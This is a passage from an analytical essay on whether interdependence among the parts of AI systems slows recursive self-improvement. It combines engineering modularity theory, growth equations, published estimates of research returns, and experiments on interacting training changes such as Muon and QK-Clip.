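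### Computer chips and jet engines

If interdependence slows improvement, engineers have a reason to remove it. But in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002) argued that the laws of nature prevent mechanical products from becoming as modular as computer chips, which some had said they should. In his view, the main difference is how much power each needs. Chips can process information with very little power, so their designers are free to divide them into modules, while the designers of a jet engine have much less freedom because it has to handle a great deal of power.

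Part of the reason is impedance, which in a simple circuit is just electrical resistance. Suppose a source of current feeds a component whose resistance is 1,000 times its own. The component receives 99.9% of the source's voltage. If an engineer connects a second identical component beside it, both receive 99.8%, and the first works as well as it did before. Chip designers isolate components by creating mismatches like this. Only about 0.4% of the power the source could deliver gets through, but this hardly matters when the purpose is to send a signal.

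Such a loss is unacceptable in a machine that has to deliver power. A source delivers the most power to a component whose resistance equals its own, and that component receives half the source's voltage. Connecting a second identical component reduces this to a third, which cuts the power reaching the first by more than half. Transferring power efficiently requires the two sides of a connection to match, so changing one side requires changing the other.

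High power also brings large side effects. A machine that handles 10 megawatts and loses 1% as heat has to get rid of 100 kilowatts, and that heat affects parts that have no intended connection with its source. Basnet and Magee report Whitney's argument that designers of such machines spend much of their effort predicting and controlling these effects. Limits on weight and space create further links, because one part often has to do several jobs. An aircraft wing provides lift and holds fuel, so an engineer who wants a thinner wing must find somewhere else for the fuel. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, likewise argue that light weight and tight packaging can rule out a fully modular design.

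The patent keywords only partly fit this contrast. Aircraft and electric power transmission have the highest counts, as Whitney would expect. But electrical telecommunications, which carries information, also ranks near the top, and MRI scanners, which are complicated and use very strong magnets, rank near the bottom. Either the contrast has many exceptions or the keywords are a poor measure of interdependence.

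The ordinary software around an AI model is like a chip in this respect. One program can read a file without using it up, so no physical law forces programmers to link their modules closely. They can still do so by accident or for convenience, as happened in the early version of Mozilla, but they can undo it. The computers that run AI models, however, use a great deal of power, and Basnet and Magee count waste heat in computers among the side effects that link one part to another. AI hardware therefore has some of the problems of a jet engine, even though its chips process information.

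A trained model is harder to classify. Its weights are numbers, and no power flows between them, so Whitney's physical argument does not apply to them, but his description of the resulting designs might. His lecture slides, *Constraints* (2011), list the features of what he calls an integral system, the opposite of a modular one: its modules share functions, it matters what is on the other side of an interface, unplanned interactions occur, and some behaviour does not come from any single module. He adds that all real systems lie between the two extremes.

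There is some reason to expect these marks in a trained model. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the model's errors, and it usually does not reward keeping functions apart. The number of weights is also limited, which may favour using the same ones for several purposes, much as the need to keep an aircraft light favours parts that do several jobs. This is only an analogy, and it would need to be tested on real models.

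Even if the parts of a trained model turned out to be as interdependent as those of a jet engine, the cause of the interdependence would still matter. An engine's designers cannot remove the links between its parts, because those links come from the power the engine has to handle. No known law similarly prevents human or AI designers from making an AI model more modular.

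## What interdependence does to a self-improvement loop

In the cost model of McNerney and colleagues, engineers keep trying new versions of components, and each halving of cost takes more attempts than the last. The technology being improved, such as a motor, does not help with the search. A better AI system, however, might do more research on its successor. Progress then accelerates if the number of attempts the system can make grows faster than the number needed for each further improvement.

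### Adding feedback to the cost model

The derivation below combines the cost model with a standard equation for self-improving AI. It does not appear in either source, and it relies on their simplifying assumptions.

Let *c* be the cost of having an AI system do a fixed amount of work, and define its capability as *A* = 1/*c*, so that halving the cost doubles the capability. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, once a design has been through many attempts, each further attempt lowers its cost by about *K* *c*^(γ*d**+1) on average. A small fall in cost raises *A* by the size of the fall divided by *c*². Each attempt therefore raises capability by about

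*K* *c*^(γ*d**−1) = *K* *A*^(1−γ*d**).

Now suppose that the system does its own research and makes attempts at a rate proportional to *A*^λ. If λ is 1, a system that is twice as capable makes twice as many useful attempts per year. If λ is less than 1, some of the extra effort goes to waste, perhaps because several AI researchers try the same idea. Multiplying the gain per attempt by the number of attempts per year gives

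d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1+λ−γ*d**).

Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, gives the standard equation as

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β),

where *C* is the computing power available for research, δ is a constant, and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. The two equations match if β = γ*d**. Economists usually treat β as a number to estimate from history. The cost model suggests one reason why it might be high, which is that many components have to turn out well in the same attempt.

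The table shows how much this matters when λ = 1 and γ = 1/2. Each design starts at a capability of 1, growing at a rate of 1 per year.

| Design complexity (*d**) | Returns to research (λ/β) | Kind of growth | Years to double | Years to grow 100-fold | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Towards a vertical asymptote at 2 years | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1 | Exponential | 0.7 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
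| 3 | 0.67 | Quadratic | 0.8 | 18 | 198 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Linear | 1 | 99 | 9,999 |

A vertical asymptote is a date before which capability passes every finite level. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. People who use such models think the models could fit well for a while and then fail as the date approaches.

The differences come from how long successive doublings take. With *d** = 1, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as many attempts as the one before, but the system now makes attempts twice as fast, so the doubling takes 71% as long. With *d** = 4, each doubling takes four times as many attempts, so it takes twice as long even at the doubled speed. In general, progress accelerates if λ is greater than γ*d**.

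The four designs look much alike over a short period. After six months, their capabilities range from 1.5 to 1.8, a difference that a rough measurement could easily miss. All four also start at the same pace in the table, which favors the interdependent designs, because once costs are low, changes that affect more components succeed less often.

Interdependence slows progress in the model but does not stop it. Even the design with *d** = 4 improves without limit. But if self-improving AI had a γ*d** of 3, which matches a typical manufactured good, a hundredfold improvement from the same starting pace would take about 5,000 years.

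The results also depend on measuring capability by cost. Ord points out that researchers usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in that measure. Similarly, the design with *d** = 2 would show only linear growth if measured by the logarithm of *A*. A vertical asymptote would remain on the logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

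Lowering the cost of the same work lets a company run more AI researchers but does not make them more intelligent, so Ord describes growth in this measure as a "labour explosion". He considers it a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody appears to have measured γ or *d** for an AI system, but economists can estimate λ/β, the returns to research, from past growth. If progress is steady, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A value of 2 means that efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles.

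Cunningham and colleagues put the return on research inputs at about 1. They take AI training to have become three times as efficient each year, so that reaching a given level of capability took a third as much computing power as the year before. Research staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a slightly higher estimate. It focuses on the cost of running AI models, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The main evidence is that the computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions has been falling. Combined with three estimates from training, this suggests that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07.

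Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The comparison also includes Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
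| Cunningham and colleagues | Training of language models | About 1 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Running and training of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

These returns are high compared with those of the economy as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for general technological progress, a return of only 0.31. For AI software, most central values are slightly above the threshold of 1, but the ranges extend from 0.4 to 4. The returns of all four designs in the earlier table fall within that range, so the estimates are compatible with anything from a vertical asymptote to linear growth.

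They also cannot isolate interdependence. A return of 1.07 implies that γ*d** is about 0.93 if λ is 1, or about 0.47 if λ is 0.5. Either value could describe a design with a few tightly linked components that are each easy to improve, or one with independent components that are harder to improve.

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and 49% of them produced self-sustaining acceleration. The two results are not fully independent, because both analyses draw on much of the same literature. Tadepalli also warns against treating the 49% as a probability.

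A second condition for acceleration in the simulations is that AI systems become able to do new kinds of research task fast enough to keep the tasks left to humans from holding everything back. This condition held in 85% of simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten between sources. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it could overstate the chance of acceleration.

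A return above 1 would produce acceleration only if research effort kept pace with capability, as it might if AI did all the research. AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They find that the increase would have to be at least 15%.

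As a rough comparison, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also think the productivity gain per point has been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold later.

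Other feedback loops can help software sustain self-improvement. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research that improves other technologies and extra output that pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a vertical asymptote within six years. Even if interdependence held software returns below 1, these other loops might make up the shortfall.

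### Does the evidence already include interdependence?

People who expect fast self-improvement can reply that these estimates already include the effect of interdependence. The estimates measure the progress of researchers working on real AI systems, who had to reject a change or fix the damage when it spoiled another component. Efficiency still grew about as fast as their effort. Lowering a return of 1.07 because AI systems are interdependent would therefore count the same obstacle twice. On this view, interdependence slows self-improvement further only if it increases, or if it does more harm when research goes faster.

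This is a good objection to treating interdependence as a separate discount on current estimates, but it does not show that those estimates will still apply once AI systems do most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive their measure by assuming steady growth, which they do not expect to continue if self-improvement takes hold.

One reason returns may fall is that the badly connected components remain. In the cost model, the component slowest to improve eventually makes up most of the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI research. Suppose a system needs two algorithms that cost $50 each. AI researchers make the first a hundred times cheaper, so the total falls to $50.50 and efficiency nearly doubles. Making the first algorithm another hundred times cheaper saves less than 50 cents. A forecast based on returns from the first improvement would therefore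 have been far too optimistic about the second. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and it ends unless AI also begins to improve the other algorithm.

They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with new architectures, where checking takes more. Interdependence could widen this gap, because a change that affects many components has to be tested with all of them. AI research might then improve the modular parts of a system quickly and leave an interdependent core that becomes increasingly troublesome. Past estimates would not reveal this if human researchers had divided their attention more evenly between the two.

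Interdependence might lower λ by making work harder to share out, since people who change connected components at the same time get in each other's way. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI automates AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such a population might do the most easily divided work first, leaving tasks that are harder to share out. If β stayed at 0.93 and λ fell from 1 to 0.75, the return would fall from 1.07 to 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

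Returns could also rise. AI researchers might learn to predict which changes fit together, or reorganise a system into more independent modules, as factory owners did when they gave each machine its own motor. Either way, fewer components would have to turn out well by luck. The past estimates include some reorganisation of this kind, but they cannot show whether AI systems would be better at it than people.

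Ord shows more generally that, without strong assumptions about how returns change, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion. Growth could be weak at one stage and much stronger later, or the reverse. He recommends also watching how returns change over time and how far the loop can be shortened.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a system benefited from each discovery immediately. In practice, researchers have to build and test a new system before it can help them. Ord argues that this delay, the generation time, matters more to the most extreme forms of growth than the size of each improvement does.

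He proves that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generations that halve in length each time, as in Solomonoff's toy model, meet the condition on time. If they instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14, and the total grows without limit even though each generation is shorter than the last.

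Larger gains cannot make up for generations that shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies capability by 2^*A*, but there is no asymptote because the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years. In another, the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to capability but takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is enough to produce an asymptote.

If generation time has a minimum, however short, only finitely many generations fit into any period, so a vertical asymptote is impossible. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, the design with *d** = 1 reaches its asymptote after two years if improvement is continuous. If each generation instead takes a year, and its gain depends on capability at the start of that year, capability goes from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15, 76, 740 and about 21,000 over six years. The growth factor per generation rises from 2 to 28 over that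 time.

Components that can only be tested together could create such a minimum. Suppose a company wants to change the optimizer, the data mixture and the training stages of a model. If the changes are independent, three teams can test them separately in small experiments that take a day. But if the value of each change depends on the others, and their combined effect appears only in a full training run, every version has to wait for that run.

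Suppose design takes 30 days and the joint test takes 90. If AI researchers cut the design time to an hour, each generation takes about 90 days instead of 120. Design is then 720 times as fast, but the whole loop is only a third faster. Any further speedup has to come from shortening the test.

The test could become faster if researchers make training more efficient. With a tenfold gain, they could finish the same run in a tenth of the time, though a company might instead use the gain to train a larger model in the same time. Researchers could also learn to predict the result of a full run from a short one. Eth and Davidson considered a loop in which AI keeps making its own training faster, though Ord does not expect this to continue indefinitely.

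Some loops, such as an AI agent editing its own instructions, already take seconds, while designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. So if further progress needs both a fast loop and a slow one, the slow one still sets the minimum time it takes.

Once generations are as short as they can be, the speed of progress depends on the gain per generation. With three-month generations, a gain of 10% each time adds up to 46% a year, and a doubling each time makes the system 16 times as capable in a year. If the percentage gain stays fixed, growth is exponential. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as generations become shorter, settle into steady but much faster exponential growth, and finally plateau.

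A minimum generation time would therefore do little to reassure someone worried about speed. Ord points out that if self-improvement only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the shape of the curve did not change.

### Limits on parallel research

With a fixed generation time, growth can accelerate only if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. One way to get larger gains is to have more AI researchers work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models exaggerate how much adding researchers can speed up progress. The models allow for waste when more researchers work in parallel, but they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

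Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them run many tests at once, but somebody would have to develop it first.

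He calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, either the amount of research effort or the technology for dividing and recombining the work limits the pace of research, whichever is scarcer. He thinks research effort has usually been scarcer. This is another weakness in the reply that past estimates already count interdependence. If human researchers rarely reached the limit on parallel work, their record is little evidence of what happens to AI researchers who do.

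Trammell describes three cases, which one can add to the growth equation by supposing that the limit on useful parallel attempts rises in proportion to *A*^*p*. If the limit applies, *p* takes the place of λ. For the design with *d** = 1, where λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the results are:

| How fast the limit rises | Example | Growth | Years to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | *p* = 1 | Vertical asymptote at 2 years | 1.8 |
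| More slowly than effort, but fast enough for acceleration | *p* = 0.75 | Vertical asymptote at 4 years | 2.7 |
| Only fast enough for steady growth | *p* = 0.5 | Exponential | 4.6 |

The figures come from the simplified equation, not from Trammell, and they leave out generation time. If *p* were below 0.5, growth would be slower than exponential. The technology for dividing up research can therefore matter as much as how hard ideas are to find.

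No company could get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Trammell's example is a model with 10 trillion weights, each restricted to 0 or 1. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far more than anyone could store, let alone test. Realistic research also includes training runs in which each step has to wait for the one before. More chips let a company do more of these runs at the same time, but shortening a single run takes better technology.

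Parallel work can help at both extremes of interdependence, because software is easy to copy. If all the components are independent, agents can improve them separately and a company can combine the best versions. If every component depends on every other, the cost model gives them all new random costs at each attempt. No attempt builds on another, so a thousand attempts on separate copies are as good as a thousand in a row, and the company keeps the best copy.

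The difficulty arises between these extremes. Suppose one agent finds a better motor and frame for a machine, while another finds a better frame and pump. The machine can have only one frame, so the company must give up one of the improvements or find a frame that suits both the new motor and the new pump. Real researchers also use the result of one experiment to choose the next, so they cannot run those experiments in parallel. The cost model ignores this.

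Combining many such discoveries takes either a great deal of computing power or several rounds of testing. Suppose 20 agents each find a change that works by itself, but the changes may interfere with one another. A company could test every combination at once, which takes one round and over a million runs. Or it could combine the changes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If one run is enough to test each pair, this takes only 19 runs but five rounds. If each run lasts three months, the five rounds take 15 months.

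Testing every combination of changes from 40 agents takes about a trillion runs. Merging the changes in pairs takes 39 runs over five or six rounds, and doubling the number of discoveries adds only one round. But the rounds must happen in sequence, however many agents are added, unless the agents can predict from the code which changes will conflict.

AI systems that do research may coordinate better than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with everything the existing ones know and can share code and experimental records without years of training. He expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit. But like Lambert, he notes that copies of one model are too similar. In his example, Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. He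 thinks AI developers should eventually be able to make their systems more varied than human teams.

The limit applies only to gains from adding researchers. AI systems might also become better at choosing experiments and so need fewer. For these reasons, Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He claims that forecasts of whether and when it happens depend on a quantity that researchers have hardly studied.

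He proposes measuring it by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Every group would have the same amount of time. The results would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work or spend their effort on coordination, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. Comparing groups over a fixed period would help separate the limit on parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If researchers also compared problems whose parts the agents could improve separately with problems whose parts affect one another, they could measure how much of the limit comes from interdependence.

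## How interdependent the parts of current AI systems are

The design complexity of AI systems is unknown, but researchers have measured how much changes to a model affect each other. Most of their experiments use small models, so the results are better evidence about which parts are linked than about how strong the links are in models as large as those AI companies train.

### The four-run test

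Researchers can test whether two changes interact by training the same model four times: with neither change, with only change A, with only change B, and with both. They then compare the gain from making both changes with the gain they would expect from the separate results.

Suppose a model needs 100 hours of training to reach a certain score. A new optimizer alone cuts this to 80 hours, and a new data mixture alone cuts it to 70. If neither change affects the other, the data mixture should still save 30% of the time that remains, so training with both should take 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 hours. The fourth run shows whether it does:

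| Hours with both changes | Interpretation | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Each change makes the other more useful | 0.80 |
| 56 | The changes are independent | 1 |
| 65 | The gains overlap, though both together still beat either alone | 1.16 |
| 110 | The changes conflict, and both together are worse than neither | 1.96 |

The ratio in the last column is

(*T*(both) × *T*(neither)) / (*T*(A) × *T*(B)),

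where *T* is the training time.

One could also add the savings. Separately the changes save 20 and 30 hours, so together they should save 50. If the work takes 56 hours with both changes, they would count as overlapping slightly. Researchers usually multiply gains in time or computing power and add reductions in loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. A weak interaction can appear or disappear depending on whether gains are added or multiplied.

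How interdependent components appear also depends on how researchers tune their settings. A new optimizer may do badly with the old learning rate (the size of the steps it takes) but well with one chosen for it. If researchers keep the old rate, they will find a conflict that a little tuning would have removed. If they retune the rate for each run, they are treating the optimizer and its settings as one component, so the test no longer shows the link between them, even though it still exists.

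Testing all pairs among 20 changes takes 211 runs: one with no changes, 20 with one change and 190 with two. These runs would still miss any benefit that appears only when three changes are combined. Researchers should also repeat each run, because the same recipe gives slightly different results from different random starting weights.

### Do separate gains add up?

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up their experience with the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if engineers alter one input to a model, training may change how much the model relies on all the others. The phrase is a warning that such links are everywhere, but some can be too weak to matter.

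Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, measured the strength of such links in a small language model that uses about 51 million weights at a time. The study combined five published improvements:

- mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network;
- Muon, a newer optimizer, in place of the standard AdamW;
- a hybrid design that replaces most attention layers with a running memory;
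- extra normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size;
- a gate on the output of each attention layer.

Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. On average, the experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the extra normalisation by 0.019, while the gate made no clear difference. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 in both rounds. The gain from the experts is partly due to size, since those models had about three times as many weights in total.

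The interactions between pairs were smaller than the main gains, but most of the larger ones appeared again when Sengupta repeated the runs. The published averages allow an approximate four-run test for each pair. The table gives reductions in loss, averaged over the other three changes:

| Pair | First change only | Second change only | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, hybrid | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
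| Muon, gate | 0.062 | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.049 |
| Experts, extra normalisation | 0.087 | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.118 |

The gains from Muon and the hybrid overlap, while the experts and the extra normalisation reinforce each other. The gate seems to help without Muon and to do slight harm with it. These results depend on the assumption that effects involving three changes are negligible. Because Sengupta tested only half the combinations, the joint effect of Muon and the gate could not be separated from that of the other three changes.

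Even a small interaction can equal a lot of computing power at scale. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing power. At that ratio, the overlap between Muon and the hybrid, about 0.7% of the loss, could be equivalent to up to 13% of the computing power. Researchers would still adopt both, but an overlap of that size could reverse the decision to adopt a minor refinement. When Sengupta added only the gate to the plain model, the loss fell by 0.019, so a researcher who ran only that test would have adopted the gate.

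Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a much larger interaction. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced four of its components with older versions, one at a time. Multiplying the separate efficiency losses suggested that the four newer components together made training 3.55 times as efficient. When the researchers reverted all four at once, they found that the newer components had made training only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do far worse than it did in a Model T.

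They describe the gains as "sub-multiplicative", but this need not mean that the components overlap, because they removed parts from the new design, whereas the four-run test adds parts to the old one. Suppose there were only two new components, and removing either one made the modern design 1.88 times less efficient. The modern design is 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, so a design with only one new component would be 1.33/1.88 = 0.71 times as efficient as the old one. Each component would reduce efficiency alone but increase it when added to the other, which is the complementarity that Goertzel's idea of synergy predicts.

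The size of the effect is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7. With the higher figure, each component in the two-component example would be useful alone (2.7/1.88 ≈ 1.4), and the two would reinforce each other only moderately. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) also found that no single component of a mature training recipe matched the performance of the whole.

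In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI agent look for improvements to nanochat, a small language model. His program, autoresearch, has the agent edit the training code, run a short experiment and keep the change if the loss falls. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. The gains added up, and they carried over from a model with 12 layers to one with 24. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 0.6% for each change kept.

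Garry's List reproduces changes from one run of autoresearch, and most of them adjust settings, such as using a smaller batch of text per step or a shorter attention window. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that in a later round the agent also made useful changes to the architecture, and training time fell to 1.65 hours.

A search of this kind is weaker evidence of independence than a four-run test. The agent tries each change on top of those it has already kept, so it never measures what the later changes would have done alone. It also discards any change that would have helped only in combination with another. Still, 20 successive improvements to a model that Karpathy had already tuned carefully would be surprising if every part depended on every other. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, searches of fully interdependent systems stopped after about five improvements.

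### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Small experiments are useful to an AI company only if the results hold for large models. Nanochat is unusually well suited to carrying results over to larger models. According to its description on GitLink, the user chooses only the number of layers, and the program calculates the width, learning rates, length of training and other settings from that. So when Karpathy doubled the number of layers, the program adjusted many linked settings.

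Such rules are needed because the best learning rate depends on both model size and the optimizer. The best-known method for finding them is μP (maximal update parameterisation), which Qiu and colleagues extended to newer optimizers. Under μP, one training step should change each layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is.

Suppose a layer adds up signals from 1,000 inputs, and the optimizer Adam changes the weight on each input by a similar small amount. With 2,000 inputs there are twice as many small changes to add up, so the output would change twice as much. The learning rate therefore has to fall by half. Muon limits the size of the update to the layer as a whole, so its learning rate should follow

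√(number of outputs / number of inputs),

which stays the same if both double. An engineer who switches from Adam to Muon needs a new learning rate and also a new rule for changing it as the model grows.

Poorly chosen settings can make an optimizer look much better or worse than it is. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested eleven optimizers, several of which were reputed to train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. They found that changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe could double its training speed. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

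Good settings for one optimizer were often bad for another. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the similar optimizer Lion. The best optimizer also depended on the amount of data. Muon performed best with an ordinary amount for the model's size, but two other optimizers did better than Muon with eight times as much.

Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage has to shrink. When they scaled the learning rate and weight decay by their rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The advantage quickly vanished when they scaled these settings incorrectly. They suspect that poor settings for the larger models explain most of the disagreement between studies. But the two results may not conflict directly, because Wen and colleagues measured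 their lowest figure with eight times the usual data. Both groups worked with models far smaller than the leading ones.

The rules do not have to be exact. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that under Muon the best learning rate shifts as GPT-2 models become wider, but the loss changes so little around the best value that a rate chosen on a small model is still nearly ideal for a larger one. The landscape is smooth around this optimum, unlike the random landscapes in Kauffman's model. Choosing between two architectures this way is harder, because there may be no series of small steps from one to the other.

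The optimizer, the width of the model and the learning rate remain tightly linked under scaling rules, but the rules let an engineer adjust the learning rate in advance, as the informed designer does in the cost model.

### When one change requires another

The best-documented case of strong interdependence in a large model also involves Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how a language model with about a trillion weights was trained. Its developers chose Muon because, in their earlier experiments, models trained with it had learned more from the same amount of data than models trained with AdamW. But when they tried Muon on a model with 53 billion weights, it made the attention scores explode.

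Attention scores determine how much each word in a text affects how the model processes another. In the trial, some scores soon passed 1,000, which usually causes sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes ruins the training run. One standard remedy caps the scores, but the quantities used to compute them keep growing. Another, QK-Norm, would not work with the memory-saving form of attention that the developers had chosen.

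They therefore invented a third remedy, QK-Clip. After each training step, it checks the largest score in each attention head, one of the many units that compute attention in parallel. If the score is above 100, it shrinks the weights that produced the score. With QK-Clip, they trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without any jumps in the loss.

Swapping only the optimizer would probably have made the large model unstable, so Muon and QK-Clip had to be introduced together. A small trial might not have revealed the instability. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) checked for exploding attention scores in a model with 160 million weights and normalised attention, and found none.

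Once someone has found such a pair, others can adopt both parts together. *Motif 3* (2026) also used Muon with QK-Clip. But QK-Clip does not always help. In experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found that attention scores did not grow, so QK-Clip was unnecessary, and that it did harm with one variant of Muon.

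Muon can also disturb other parts of a model, as the title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) indicates. Balancing a layer means giving each expert a reasonable share of the work. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a model with 30 billion weights.

In the first trial, a penalty for dividing work unevenly seemed to make the experts' workloads too equal. In the second, two of the 48 layers became badly unbalanced, although the average across all layers looked normal. The developers traced the imbalance to a change in the penalty and its interaction with the optimizer. Their fixes included a weaker penalty, a lower learning rate, and AdamW instead of Muon for the part that assigns work to experts. They also began measuring balance over more text at once.

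After a trillion tokens, the average score on 22 tests was 47.8 in the first trial, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The developers also changed the data, so these scores don't measure how much any one fix contributed. The same imbalance returned later in the main run, but it was milder at the point where the second trial had stopped.

Faults in the data were easier to isolate. Trial versions of the model sometimes produced what looked like a secret access key, or answered a request for dinner suggestions with an unrelated grammar quiz. Each behaviour came from one source or processing step among more than a thousand sets of data, and the developers could fix it without redesigning the rest. Choosing how much of each source to use may be harder, because the total amount of training is limited and using more of one source leaves less for the others.

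### Gains that appear only in large or long runs

Some improvements become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. But four smaller changes, which they undid together, gave the same gain at every size they tested.

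They extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and estimate that moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer produced a 352-fold gain. This change would account for 72% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is very uncertain because none of their models had more than 29 million weights. When they varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the total gain from all the changes ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

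Hanson claimed that high-level architecture makes only a modest difference, and he proposed an experiment to test its importance. The Transformer may have brought an efficiency gain of the size he said could put one team suddenly far ahead, which would count against his claim. But the gain grew as companies bought more computing power, so whoever adopted the Transformer first did not get all of it at once.

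Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs might do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. A company that tests every idea on small models first would reject such designs. Tests on small models can also miss coding errors. In Sengupta's experiment, faulty code let the model see the next word it was supposed to predict. Tests on narrower models had not caught the fault because it occurred only at particular widths.

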